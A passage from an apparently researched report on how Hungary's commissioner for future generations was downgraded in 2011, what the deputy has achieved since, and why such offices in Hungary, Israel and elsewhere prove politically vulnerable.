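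The council soon annoyed the new government. On 8 November 2010, MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* reported the council's criticism that the draft budget did not show in enough detail how the government had arrived at its main figures. For example, the planned public-sector wage bill did not fall as the government's own assumptions implied it should. In December, parliament dismissed the council's members and withdrew its funding, according to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*. WordDisk instead reports a cut from 835 million forints to 10 million.

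Parliament replaced the original council with three unpaid members, including the governor of the central bank and the president of the State Audit Office. The council's head, George Kopits, resigned the following February, citing an "evident cessation of trust" in him, according to AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns*. *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), on the economics blog Mainly Macro, said the government had "effectively abolished" the council, and Kopits (2011) called it "short-lived" in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*.

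The official view was that the council had become stronger. Domokos, president of the State Audit Office, argued that Hungary needed new rules because neither his office nor other independent institutions had prevented years of overspending and rising debt. This was slightly unfair to the council, which had existed for less than two years. But he was right that its formal powers had grown. The Fundamental Law required the council's consent before parliament could pass a budget, and the Venice Commission worried that this gave unelected people a veto over parliament's most important decision.

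The council had gained something close to a veto after losing the analysts who could have advised it on when to use one. The government could point to the stronger mandate and call the change a reform. Fülöp's post changed in a similar way in 2011, when the constitution contained more about future generations but their representative had fewer means of acting on it.

### The data protection commissioner and the European court

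András Jóri became data protection commissioner on 29 September 2008 for a six-year term. A transitional provision of the Fundamental Law ended it almost three years early, on 31 December 2011. The Venice Commission had asked Hungary that June not to use the transition to remove people elected by earlier parliaments. A new data protection authority replaced Jóri's office the next day. It was headed by Péterfalvi, who had planned the ombudsmen's merger. The President had appointed him for nine years on the prime minister's proposal.

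European Union law protected Jóri's office but not Fülöp's. A directive required every member state to have a data protection authority that worked "with complete independence". The European Commission objected in January 2012 and took Hungary to court in June. No equivalent law required Hungary to have a commissioner for future generations.

The Hungarian government argued in its defence that independence meant freedom from instructions while in office, not a right to keep the job. It said that member states could choose their own institutional model, and that changing the model was an objective reason to end a term. It added that Jóri had disagreed with the new arrangement and had said he would not lead the new authority.

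The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12, 2014). It accepted that Hungary could reorganise its authority as it liked, but held that Hungary had to let Jóri finish his term as commissioner. If a state can end a term early whenever it restructures an office, the holder may try to please the government in advance, which the court called "prior compliance". The old and new bodies also had essentially the same tasks, so the change of model could not justify removing him.

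On 8 April 2014, the court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law and ordered it to pay the costs. The ruling did not put Jóri back in office, annul Péterfalvi's appointment or revive the old institution. The court noted that Hungary had to take whatever measures the judgment required, but deciding on those measures was not part of the case. It refused a Hungarian request to declare that Péterfalvi's term was unaffected. Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* inferred from this refusal that Jóri should get his job back, but less than six months of his term remained.

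Earlier pressure from the European Commission may have had a more practical effect. The Commission had also complained that the new law made it too easy to remove the head of the authority and gave the President and prime minister a role in the removal. Hungary amended those rules in April 2012, before the case reached the court, which gave Jóri's successor better protection.

The court's reasoning would fit Fülöp's case fairly well. Parliament had elected him under the same 1993 act as Jóri, then restructured the institution before his term ended. It is hard to say that an official left without his staff, his budget or his right to open a case has served out his term, though a government lawyer could have argued that Fülöp, unlike Jóri, kept a job.

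### How much of this was aimed at Fülöp?

Critics of the government saw the merger as part of a wider seizure of power. Three days before it took effect, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and others wrote to Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, saying that Fidesz was gaining control of state institutions by changing the law and replacing their heads early (HCLU, 2011). Their examples included the election committee, the broadcasting authority and three of the parliamentary commissioners.

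The Fiscal Council and Jóri's removal support this view. It fits the other two commissioners less well, since they became deputies and kept working. Máté Szabó, whom the previous parliament had elected, stayed in charge until September 2013, so Fidesz did not immediately install its own ombudsman. The coalition still gained from the change, because one person would now decide what the ombudsman's office investigated, and if the coalition kept its two-thirds majority, it could choose the next ombudsman without the opposition.

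Fülöp had given the authorities reasons to dislike him. In 2011 he published his findings on the nuclear waste store at Bátaapáti, after investigating for two and a half to three years while officials were reluctant to hand over documents. He found that Hungary had no proper rules for disposing of such waste. He also said the government had not prepared the expansion of the Paks nuclear power plant carefully enough. He examined the red sludge disaster of October 2010, when a reservoir at an alumina plant burst and flooded nearby villages. Five authorities had passed responsibility for the reservoir's safety back and forth for about 15 years, and none had checked the dams.

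But most of this was at least as embarrassing for the Socialists. The decision on Paks dated from 2008, when they were in government, and the neglect of the reservoir went back well before 2010. One of Fülöp's longest quarrels was with Imre Szabó, a former Socialist environment minister, over the sale of emission rights. They were still arguing about it at the hearing in May 2012, where Imre Szabó nevertheless promised his party would restore the office in full if it had the chance. Fülöp said he had been tough on the new government as well, and he had opposed the parts of its water-management reform that he examined.

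Nobody from the coalition attacked Fülöp at either hearing. Nagy asked people not to bury the new system before it had started. The only Fidesz member who spoke in May, Béla Turi-Kovács, disagreed with Fülöp about complaints against village livestock, and thought that people who moved to the country could put up with a crowing cockerel. Politicians may be less polite in private, and Fülöp's remark about eradicating the office suggests that some of them were. But the Fiscal Council lost its money a few weeks after it criticised the budget, and there is no similar sequence of events in Fülöp's case.

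The coalition may have had a personal grudge against Fülöp, but the downgrade can be explained without one. The coalition wanted a single ombudsman, and its treatment of the Fiscal Council had already shown how little it valued independent advice. Fülöp's allies in the churches and environmental groups had enough influence to keep future generations in the title of a deputy, but they could not secure the old post's powers for that deputy.

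## What has the Hungarian deputy achieved since 2012?

Fülöp's successors have helped overturn or correct several laws that threatened forests, groundwater and nature reserves. They did this mainly as advisers, because only the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights can open an investigation or take a law to the Constitutional Court. They have had much less success in getting parliament to pass new laws.

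### Two deputies in fourteen years

Marcel Szabó (not to be confused with Máté Szabó, the Commissioner at the time) became deputy in October 2012, within two months of Fülöp's departure. Parliament elected him for six years, but he served only four before it made him a judge of the Constitutional Court in the autumn of 2016. The deputy's post then stayed empty until February 2017.

His successor, Gyula Bándi, had founded a training programme for environmental lawyers. At his hearing, he named animal protection, air pollution, soil and energy efficiency as major issues, Daily News Hungary reported. László Székely, the Commissioner who nominated him, left office before Bándi's first term ended, but the next Commissioner, Ákos Kozma, nominated him again in 2022. Bándi's second term runs until about the end of 2028.

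Both men won far more than the two-thirds of votes they needed. Fidesz and its ally held only about two-thirds of the seats throughout, so some opposition members must have voted for the deputy each time. Perhaps the parties trusted both candidates, or perhaps the post no longer had enough power to be worth contesting.

Like Szabó, Kozma became a constitutional judge, according to Sándor Palota's *Head of State nominates new ombudsman*, a notice from the President's office. Parliament can therefore offer a more prestigious job to the officials who examine its laws. This need not have influenced either man, but anyone hoping for such a promotion has a reason to be careful.

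### What the deputy can do without asking

Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, lists the eight tasks that the law gives the deputy. He can do four of them more or less alone:

- warn institutions and the public about a threat to the rights of a large group of people, especially future generations
- monitor the national strategy on sustainable development
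- propose new laws or amendments
- present Hungary's arrangements for future generations abroad

The other four, such as asking for an investigation, go through the Commissioner. Under the text of the 2011 act published by the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, the Commissioner is also the deputy's employer in most respects but cannot dismiss him. The deputy's Hungarian title, *szószóló*, means something like "spokesperson", which describes the job better than "ombudsman", the term used in the English version.

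An early case showed how much the Commissioner's consent mattered. While Fülöp was still independent, he asked the Constitutional Court to review the abolition of the separate ombudsmen. The merger then made the Commissioner, who ran the merged office, Fülöp's legal successor in the case. The Commissioner did not want to continue it, and in June 2012 the court rejected the petition.

When the offices merged, no one inherited Fülöp's right to call on a polluter to stop, or to sue if the polluter refused. Krajnyák notes that Fülöp had seldom used these powers, partly because using them came close to doing the environmental authorities' work. The practical loss was therefore smaller than the legal one, especially as the deputy can still ask for the merged office to join lawsuits like the one over the radar at Pécs.

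The deputy's position has also improved somewhat since 2012. Parliament extended the deputies' powers in 2013, and the office set up a secretariat for them. Krajnyák also reports that their staff grew and they appeared more often in the media. She gives no staff numbers, so it's hard to say how far staffing has recovered from the four people Fülöp had at the end.

The deputy's right to speak publicly also depends partly on the Commissioner's office, which runs the website. In November 2025 several documents by the other deputy, who covers national minorities, disappeared from it. They dealt with segregation in church schools and with a law that lets local councils protect their "identity". She thought the law put fundamental rights at risk. Népszava's *Az alapvető jogok biztosa tavaly még eltávolította a kirekesztésre figyelmeztető dokumentumokat* (2026) blames the Commissioner, by then Imre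 Juhász, for removing them. In June 2026, after the change of government, Juhász investigated the identity law himself and published a report on much the same problem.

Part of this may have an innocent explanation, since a new minorities deputy took over on 4 November and her page was being rebuilt, according to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *The mandate of Dr. Laura Gyeney commenced on 4 November, 2025*. But a change of deputy is a poor reason to remove the previous deputy's legal opinions. Bándi's statements continued to appear, including one on urban soil a month later.

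### A sample of the work

Most of the deputy's output consists of opinions and general statements. Krajnyák's examples cover national parks (2014), a rare species of mole rat (2015), soil (2016), groundwater (2017), waste collection (2018) and the landscape (2021). She says she chose them arbitrarily, and she does not count the statements by year. But the examples show that the office kept working under both deputies and that its work remained almost entirely environmental.

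In 2014 Marcel Szabó also started an international network of institutions for future generations, whose members adopted a memorandum in Budapest calling for a United Nations high commissioner for future generations. Hungary was then promoting this type of office abroad after weakening its own. In 2018, under Bándi, the deputy's office reviewed Hungary's progress on five of the UN's sustainable development goals, and the government annexed the review to its own report to a UN forum.

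At home, Bándi suggested in 2018 making Lake Balaton a legal person, so that the law would permit only developments that did not endanger it. New Zealand's Whanganui River had become a legal person the year before. He had more concrete success against a building decree in a nearby town. At his request, the Commissioner challenged the decree before Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, which annulled the disputed provisions.

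His most ambitious proposal, in 2019, concerned who should pay for pollution. It had several parts:

- Companies whose activities might damage the environment would have to provide financial guarantees in advance.
- The state would keep separate funds for cases where it had to act at once, or where the polluter was unknown or did not pay.
- A new act would deal with old damage, since the relevant European Union directive does not cover anything that happened before 30 April 2007.
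- The land register would record pollution, so that buyers could find out about it.

This is a good subject for an officer who represents future people, because the cost of an unfunded clean-up rises while the state waits, and later generations have to pay it. Several ministries, the Prosecutor General's Office and parliament's committee on sustainable development had contributed to the proposal, but parliament had not adopted it by the time Krajnyák finished her study in 2023. Fülöp also struggled to get his larger ideas adopted before the merger, such as ending subsidies for polluting activities, so the merger is probably not the main reason.

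### The forest case

Article P of the Fundamental Law, the clause on the nation's common heritage, requires the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for future generations. The Constitutional Court applied it to forests in July 2020, in Decision 14/2020. The deputy played a larger part in this case than in any other.

Bándi argued that certain provisions of the Forest Act and the Nature Protection Act broke the principle of non-derogation, which forbids the state from lowering a level of environmental protection it has already reached. The principle goes back to the court's 1994 ruling. Article P added a specific reference to forests as part of the heritage that the state must preserve for later generations.

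The deputy could not take this argument to court himself, so he asked the Commissioner to petition. The Commissioner agreed, and the court annulled the provisions. The case therefore shows what the deputy can do when the Commissioner cooperates. If the Commissioner had refused, the deputy could have published the same argument, but he would have needed someone else with the right to petition to take it to court.

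The court's reasoning applied to more than forests. The court derived from Article P what lawyers call the public trust doctrine, under which the state holds the nation's natural heritage as a trustee for future generations. The state may use this heritage but not deplete it, which limits how it can exploit such assets or transfer them to new owners. The court added that the state must protect them even against the present generation's economic interests, and that the Commissioner and the deputy together have a "crucial institutional role" in this.

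### Can constitutional text make up for a weaker office?

The forest case was one of four in which, by Krajnyák's account, the deputy influenced how the court read the constitution.

| Decision | What was in dispute | What the deputy did | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28/2017 | The sale of land in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected areas | Submitted an opinion jointly with the Commissioner | Found a breach of Article P, because no law guaranteed the land's protection after a sale |
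| 13/2018 | Unlimited drilling of wells | Wrote an opinion that the President used in his petition | Declared the rules unconstitutional |
| 4/2019 | How authorities disclose environmental findings in their decisions | Argued that access to such information is essential to environmental protection | Required clearer rules |
| 14/2020 | Weaker protection of forests | Asked the Commissioner to petition | Annulled the rules |

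This is a respectable record for an official with no right to petition the Constitutional Court. Fülöp's office had that right and had brought one case by the end of 2009, although it was then less than two years old.

The decision on wells best supports the view that the constitution's text has partly made up for the weaker office. The court interpreted Article P using the work of the American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, who argues that each generation should leave the next a comparable range of choices, quality of life and access to natural resources. (In Israel, Shoham had arrived at a similar principle about the range of choices.) In 2011 Fülöp had asked for the principles of precaution and prevention to be in the Fundamental Law, but parliament left them out. Seven years later, in the wells decision, the court read precaution into the constitution as a requirement, citing an opinion by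 the deputy.

The ruling was also useful outside court, because it made Bándi's comments on a later bill much harder to ignore. When parliament debated another bill to make irrigation wells easier to build in 2020, he could point out that the court had already placed groundwater under Article P. He objected that the bill did not divide water fairly between present and future generations. The Commissioner's annual report concluded that the final act was better than the first draft, but parliament left some of Bándi's concerns for the government to settle.

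Article P may not deserve all the credit, however. The principle of non-derogation is older than the Fundamental Law, so the court might have annulled the forest provisions under the previous constitution too. Marcel Szabó was a constitutional judge when the court decided all four cases, and some of his colleagues may have needed little persuading. Krajnyák also picked successful examples and relied partly on Bándi's own writings. A full list of the deputy's requests, including those the Commissioner declined, could look less impressive.

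The larger limit is that a court mostly deals with laws that parliament has already passed. Article P helped to stop parliament from weakening the protection of forests, but it did not lead parliament to adopt the 2019 proposal on pollution. It also cannot replace investigations like the one at Pécs, where Fülöp's staff studied the site and found that the radar would endanger drinking water. The constitution has therefore made up for some of what the office lost in disputes over legislation, but for very little of what it lost in disputes with polluters and local authorities.

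The court's ruling against the government's side is still notable. In June 2026 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) argued that nobody could rely on this court in politically sensitive cases, because the previous majority had chosen its members. If that is right, the disputes over forests and wells were probably not sensitive enough for politics to affect the rulings. A dispute about a large power plant or a favoured investor would be a harder test of Article P.

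### Why the whole institution lost its A status

In 2022 the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, which grades such bodies against standards endorsed by the United Nations, lowered the Hungarian Commissioner's grade from A (full compliance) to B (partial compliance). The alliance's accreditation committee had recommended the change in 2021. It found that the Commissioner had not engaged adequately with several human rights issues, including media pluralism, the independence of judges, and issues affecting ethnic minorities, LGBTI people, refugees and migrants.

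These reasons have little to do with future generations. According to Krajnyák, the alliance's own 2021 publications cited the deputy's review of the sustainable development goals. But the grade applies to the whole institution, so the deputy now belongs to a body with lower international standing, regardless of his own work. Fülöp had a separate office, so he would not have been blamed for another commissioner's silence.

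The criticism also affects the deputy indirectly, because the Commissioner, whom the alliance found too passive, decides which of the deputy's cases go forward. In an opinion on the Constitutional Court's rules, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) similarly wrote that under the previous government, the few officials who could ask the court to review a law in the abstract, including the Commissioner, did not go against the government's interests and failed to act as a counterweight. The forest petition is an exception, although perhaps not one that harmed the government much.

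### A new two-thirds majority

On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party won a two-thirds majority, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties. That evening its leader, Péter Magyar, told eight senior office-holders to resign by the end of May. They included the President of the Republic, the Prosecutor General and the heads of the Constitutional Court and the State Audit Office. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026) lists all eight, and the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights is not among them. None of the eight had resigned by the deadline.

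Report's *Imre Juhász* (2026) shows that Juhász was still Commissioner on 18 June, when he spoke about AI and work at an ombudsmen's summit in Baku. He may have stayed off Magyar's list because he has less power to obstruct a new government. He can challenge a law before the Constitutional Court, but he cannot delay legislation himself. The Helsinki Committee's main practical worry about the President was his power to do so.

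Parliament adopted the 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz and its ally boycotted the vote (Telex, *Hungarian Parliament passes law ousting Orbán-allied president*, 2026). President Tamás Sulyok then signed it, although it ended his term (Telex, *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate*, 2026). The government had allowed five days for public comment. Critics who supported the aim of restoring the rule of law objected to the haste, and Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) said the plans to remove office-holders lacked due process safeguards.

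The parts of the amendment that took effect in July leave Article P and Article 30, the basis of the deputy's post, unchanged. They do not bring back an independent commissioner for future generations. The Socialists promised in 2012 to restore one, but Tisza now has the votes to do it.

Two other changes may still affect the deputy's work. One repeals the limits on the Constitutional Court's review of laws on public finances. Those limits were an extra obstacle to any petition claiming that a budget or tax law sacrificed future generations' interests, so the deputy can now suggest such a petition with a better chance that the court will consider it. This could be important, since even Fülöp had no influence on the 2010 budget.

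The other change sets a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. The Helsinki Committee expected the draft to remove the court's president and three other members. Their successors will help decide how much force Article P has in practice. Bándi, born in 1955, is over 70, but the limit does not apply to ombudsmen or their deputies.

In the preamble to the seventeenth amendment, *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása* (2026), members of the Hungarian Parliament declared that they would write a new constitution after wide consultation. The governing majority planned to start this work in September 2026, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek report in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026) that Tisza accepts that the process should not be rushed. The drafters will have to decide whether to keep Article P. If they keep its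 wording, the rulings on forests and groundwater should remain useful. If they change it, a future government could argue that the old rulings no longer apply.

They will also have to decide whether the deputy should become independent again and, if so, what happens to Bándi, whom the previous parliament elected and who has about two years left. The Helsinki Committee argues that a reorganisation may end an official's term if it makes the institution more independent, but not if its real purpose is to remove the person. Restoring the old office would do far more for independence than the 2011 merger did. Parliament could avoid removing Bándi by letting him finish his term in the new post, an option it did not offer Fülöp.

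## What made the two offices politically vulnerable?

The politicians whom the commissioners were supposed to correct could abolish or weaken both offices without losing much. This explains the abolition and the downgrading better than the commissioners' powers do, although in Hungary the new government's overhaul of independent institutions also mattered a great deal.

### Three explanations

Many writers on these offices think that strong powers provoke abolition. Rose calls this the "inverted bootstrap objection", in which a commissioner with real influence will eventually clash with elected politicians, who will then abolish the office. But the strength of an office may matter little, and offices may be abolished when the people they constrain can easily do so. They may also be abolished in wider political upheavals that have little to do with them, such as when a new government reorganises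 the state.

| Explanation | What one would expect in Israel | What one would expect in Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Strong powers provoke abolition | Members complain about delayed bills, and relent if the commissioner gives up the power of delay | The government acts after Fülöp uses his strongest powers, and leaves weaker watchdogs alone |
| Offices fall in wider upheavals | The Knesset closes or reshapes other bodies at the same time | The government treats several independent bodies alike, whatever they have done |
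| Offices fall when ending them is cheap | The office ends when that takes the least effort, even if few members are angry at the time | The office is safe until one side has two-thirds of the seats, and then keeps only what its supporters can make costly to remove |

These explanations are compatible, since a powerful office can also be easy to close. But they lead to different predictions about timing and about which offices in other countries would have survived.

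### Did strong powers provoke the politicians?

This explanation fits Israel poorly if it refers to legal powers. The House Committee heard no complaints about delays in 2006, and Shoham's later offer to give up the power of delay did not stop the repeal. Some members did resent his publicity and his opposition to budget clauses, but a commissioner with no legal powers can cause the same resentment. Removing the power of delay would therefore probably not have saved the office.

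Hungary fits a little better, because the merger removed the powers that made Fülöp unusual, such as taking polluters to court. But the same reform also merged the ombudsmen for civil rights and for minorities, who did not have those powers. Parliament had already removed the Fiscal Council's analysts, although the council could only criticise a budget, not stop it.

Rose tested the idea on eight independent offices, four of which no longer exist. He gave each office one point for each of 21 possible design features, covering its instruments, the stages of policy-making and branches of government it could reach, and its legal basis. Hungary's original commissioner scored 19 and Israel's 15, the two highest totals. The Hungarian deputy scored 13 and the Welsh commissioner 12, and both posts still exist.

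Weak offices have closed as well as strong ones. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations, which had the lowest score, 6, could do little more than publish and advise. It lasted from 1993 to 1995. The UK's Sustainable Development Commission, which also scored near the bottom, closed in 2011. Rose concludes that an office does best with a medium amount of power.

This is a lot to conclude from eight cases, and the Israeli score is open to question. Three of its 15 points depend on the power of delay. Rose gives one for a temporary veto, one for having an instrument that others cannot ignore, and one for a role at the stage when parliament adopts a law. Because the Hebrew text left the timetable to the committee chair, one could reasonably withhold all three. Israel would then score 12, the same as Wales, and only one very strong office would have been abolished or downgraded.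 Malta's Guardian of Future Generations also does not fit the pattern, because it ties with the British commission near the bottom of the scale but still exists.

New Zealand's earlier Commission for the Future had weak powers and still lasted only from 1977 to 1982, about as long as Israel's commission. Giving an office weak powers to avoid provoking anyone may therefore do very little to help it survive.

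Wales offers the best case for giving such an office modest powers. Its commissioner mostly gives advice. The post has its own act of parliament, passed in 2015, and had 28 staff when Rose studied it. By then the office had lasted longer than either Shoham's or Fülöp's and had its second commissioner.

Even so, Wales hasn't been a very hard test of whether an advisory commissioner can survive. Labour led the Welsh government throughout the period that Rose studied, so no rival party had the chance to close an office it had not created. The government also appoints the commissioner, and the government, the Welsh parliament and the Auditor General must approve the office's budget every year. Welsh politicians could therefore weaken the office considerably without amending the act. Its survival shows that an advisory commissioner can get along with a sympathetic government, but it is little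 evidence of how one would fare under an unsympathetic government.

### Von Knebel's ratings of nine institutions

In 2023 the researcher von Knebel published a comparison of institutions for future generations that ranks Wales first. According to Kopča, whose thesis builds on it, von Knebel chose nine past and present national institutions that explicitly referred to future generations in their mission statement or a similar document. He left out bodies that dealt only with the environment or with a single generation, such as children.

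He rated each institution from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: power, time horizon, range, longevity, public reception, impartiality and feasibility. Wales averaged 4.1 and was the only one above 4. Israel averaged 1.5 and New Zealand 1.2, the only two below 2.

Longevity is one of the seven dimensions, so Israel's commission lost points for having ended. Its low average therefore cannot explain why it ended or show that better offices survive.

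Longevity is one of seven dimensions, so it can move the average by at most 5/7, or about 0.7 points. Wales leads Israel by 2.6 points and would still be well ahead without it. However, some of the other ratings may also depend on what happened to the office. It is hard to rate a commission's public reception or feasibility without being influenced by the fact that its own parliament abolished it.

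Even if the ranking left out longevity, it would not show which explanation is right, because it averages scores for qualities that may have opposite effects on an office's survival. If powerful offices provoke their enemies, power should shorten an office's life, while a good public reception should lengthen it. Testing this would require comparing the separate scores with how long each office lasted, and nine institutions are too few to do that with much confidence.

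### Were the offices caught up in wider upheavals?

Hungary fits this explanation well. A new coalition rewrote the constitution and changed the fiscal, data protection and human rights watchdogs within about 18 months. The government did not need a quarrel with Fülöp to merge his office, and no particular quarrel seems to have prompted the merger.

A change of power explains Israel's case much less well. The government and the Speaker had changed in 2006, but the Knesset singled out the commission and did not reorganise its other services. The repeal came in 2010, more than a year after Rivlin had returned as Speaker, so no sudden change of power explains the repeal either.

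Rose found that all four of the independent offices that ended did so close to a change of government. This suggests a link, but the changes of government that offices survived also need to be counted. Canada's environment and sustainable development commissioner, who works within the Auditor General's office, has existed since the 1990s and survived changes of governing party in 2006 and 2015. Hungary's deputy has so far kept his post under a new government with enough votes to abolish it. A change of government seems to create an opportunity to abolish an office, but many governments do not take it.

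Research on ordinary public agencies has much larger samples. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) tested the common belief that government agencies almost never die by studying 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of the period, 251 of them (59 percent) no longer existed, though Lewis gives the figure as 62 percent.

Lewis used a Cox model, a statistical method that estimates how a given condition changes the risk that an agency will end in a particular year if it has lasted until then. The method can include agencies that still existed when the data ended, even though their full lifespans were unknown. He controlled for factors including war, unemployment and whether the agency was meant to be temporary.

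He found that an agency's yearly risk of ending rose by about 67 percent when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The risk rose by 236 percent when one party had created the agency while holding both the presidency and Congress, and the other party later won both. An agency with a normal yearly risk of 4 percent would therefore face a risk of just under 7 percent under a president of the other party, and about 13 percent after a complete change of control.

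One of his examples is a forecasting body, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. It had annoyed some members of Congress by predicting cotton prices they did not like, and Southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi that touched on race. The bureau's work had made it enemies, but they got their way only after Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953 and his agriculture secretary closed it.

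Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, place and functions in a reorganisation, even if much of the work continued elsewhere. Hungary's merger would probably have counted. But he left out purely advisory bodies, so his sample does not include the offices most like Shoham's.

His results may not hold for parliamentary systems either. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, applied the same method to 723 UK public bodies between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended. They found practically no effect from the ideological distance between the government that founded a body and the one in power. They had expected politics to matter even more in Britain, because a government with a majority there does not need the consent of a separately elected president. They suggest that bodies may adapt enough to a new government to protect themselves,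 or that parties may avoid abolishing bodies their rivals founded because they expect retaliation later.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues found that politics did matter for a different group of British bodies, the executive agencies that carry out government services. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the agencies got a lot of media attention. Whether an agency met its performance targets did not affect its survival.

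The two British findings can both be right. Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies and used budget speeches to measure how far governments had moved left or right. A new minister from the same party might share a predecessor's ideology and still see no reason to keep the predecessor's pet project. Itzik's attitude to the commission in 2006 looks more like this than an ideological quarrel. The finding about media attention also gives some support to Rachlevsky's suspicion that Shoham's publicity harmed the office, although the press covers a parliamentary watchdog differently from a body that issues driving licences.

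### How cheaply could politicians end them?

Closing an agency usually takes votes and practical work, and it draws protests from people who relied on the agency. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), argue that these obstacles deter politicians, because they cannot undo the decision and replacing one agency with another is expensive.

Small advisory bodies have little protection against abolition, as was clear in Britain in 2010, when a new coalition government reviewed 901 public bodies. *Agency termination in the UK* (O'Leary, 2015) used 618 of them to test what determined whether a body survived. Officially, a body could survive if it did precise technical work, made decisions that had to be impartial, or had to establish facts independently of politics. A parliamentary committee found that departments had applied these tests inconsistently.

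O'Leary found that advisory bodies were nearly five times less likely than other types to survive the review. This is probably a ratio of odds, because he used logistic regression. For example, if 75 percent of other bodies survived (odds of 3 to 1), odds five times lower would mean that about 38 percent of advisory bodies survived. Older bodies did slightly better, and the party that had founded them made no significant difference. He studied what the government proposed, and governments do not always carry out their proposals.

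His explanation is that advisory bodies are easy to close and have few defenders. Most had no staff or offices of their own, and departments could still consult the same experts informally. A public outcry seems unlikely over a body such as the Government Hospitality Committee on the Purchase of Wines, which was on the list.

Greasley and Hanretty similarly found that executive bodies and departments without a minister were about half as likely to end in any given year as advisory bodies. When they grouped bodies by purpose, regulators were about half as likely to end as bodies that represented a group, such as consumer councils. They think a government hesitates to close a regulator because investors would then trust the government's promises less. A commissioner for future generations is more like a consumer council than a regulator, and few investors would notice if the post were abolished.

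A commissioner for future generations also represents people who cannot defend the office, so the office depends on living supporters who value its work for their own reasons.

Fülöp had more supporters outside parliament than Shoham did. Residents and environmental groups had seen him argue their cases, and by his account civil groups helped save at least a deputy's post. Shoham mostly helped members of the Knesset, some of whom said they had hardly used his help. Rose notes that public support for the Israeli commission grew after it began work, but not enough to save the commission.

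Ministers who find it too politically risky to close a body may still remove the functions that bother them. Britain's Food Standards Agency, like Hungary's commissioner, was downgraded rather than abolished. The government had set it up in 2000 after a series of food scares, and according to press reports, the coalition government considered abolishing it in 2010. Greasley and Hanretty think the political risk helped to save it, but it lost responsibility for food labelling, where it had opposed the interests of retailers, and for checking that food is what the label says. When companies were later caught selling horse meat as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

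### Does insulation help?

One remedy is to protect an office from the politicians it may displease. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested whether this protection makes agencies last, using data on 416 US agencies to estimate how long an agency with a given design would survive.

Agencies with some kinds of protection lasted much longer. An agency that did not have to submit its budget to the normal White House review had nearly a 60 percent chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 20 percent for the others. Agencies whose heads had fixed terms had about a 35 percent chance, compared with 25 percent for the others, but this difference was only weakly significant. These figures come from a fitted curve, because the data covered hardly any of the agencies for a full 50 years.

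Fixed terms are the closest match to the protection the Israeli and Hungarian commissioners had, and they have only a modest effect. A fixed term protects the person in the post until it runs out, but it does not oblige anyone to appoint a successor. It also did not help Fülöp when parliament changed his post while he held it.

The larger problem is that Lewis measured insulation from the president. He argues that insulated agencies last because they stay close to what Congress wants, and an agency that Congress likes is hard to close. So an agency under little White House control may still depend heavily on Congress.

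The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972. As part of the legislative branch, it was outside the White House budget review, and Lewis lists it among the agencies with that protection. But it still depended on Congress for its funding. Congress ended that funding in 1995, after the Republicans had won both chambers, though it left the law that had created the office in force.

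Shoham, Israel's commissioner, had some independence from the government but very little from the Knesset, whose bills he criticised and whose Speaker decided whether to replace him. Hungary's law did more to separate the commissioner's appointment from the bodies he scrutinised, since the President nominated him and much of his work concerned ministries and local councils. That separation lasted only until the governing parties had enough seats to change the law.

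"Cost" seems to me to understate what the cases have in common, because in both countries the people who had a reason to dislike the office could end it without anyone else's agreement.

Calling an office easy to abolish after it has been abolished risks circular reasoning. A fair test has to judge this beforehand, by how many votes a repeal needs, what happens if nobody acts, and who would protest. By these measures Israel's commission was easy to abolish from the beginning, yet three early repeal bills failed and it survived until its first term ended. Politicians therefore still need a reason to abolish a vulnerable office, but a mild one is enough when the opportunity comes. In 2006 it was enough that the Speaker thought the commission superfluous.

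In Hungary, the cost explains when the office was downgraded and why a deputy's post survived, but not why the coalition wanted a single ombudsman, which the wider overhaul explains. The commissioners' powers explain the least in both countries, though they may help explain why so few politicians defended the offices.

### How much does a high bar to repeal help?

The value of a legal safeguard depends on how often politicians who would like to abolish the office can actually do so. Suppose that in each new parliament there is a 25 percent chance of a majority that is hostile to the office and able to repeal its law. Suppose also that such a majority always acts, and that each parliament is independent of the last. The office then has a 0.75 chance of surviving each parliament. Its chance of surviving four is:

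0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.32, or about 32 percent.

If a stricter rule cut the chance of such a majority to 5 percent, the office would have about an 81 percent chance of surviving four parliaments (0.95 to the fourth power). If each parliament lasts four years, the office would probably still exist after 16 years, whereas under the less strict rule it would probably be gone.

Sixteen years is a short time for an office concerned with future generations. Over ten parliaments, or 40 years, the figures fall to about 6 percent and 60 percent, because even a small risk adds up when it recurs at every election.

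All these numbers are invented, and real parliaments are not independent of one another, since the same party often wins several elections in a row. A friendly party that stayed in power would protect the office for longer than calculated, and a hostile one would have several chances to end it.

### Why the two-thirds rule failed

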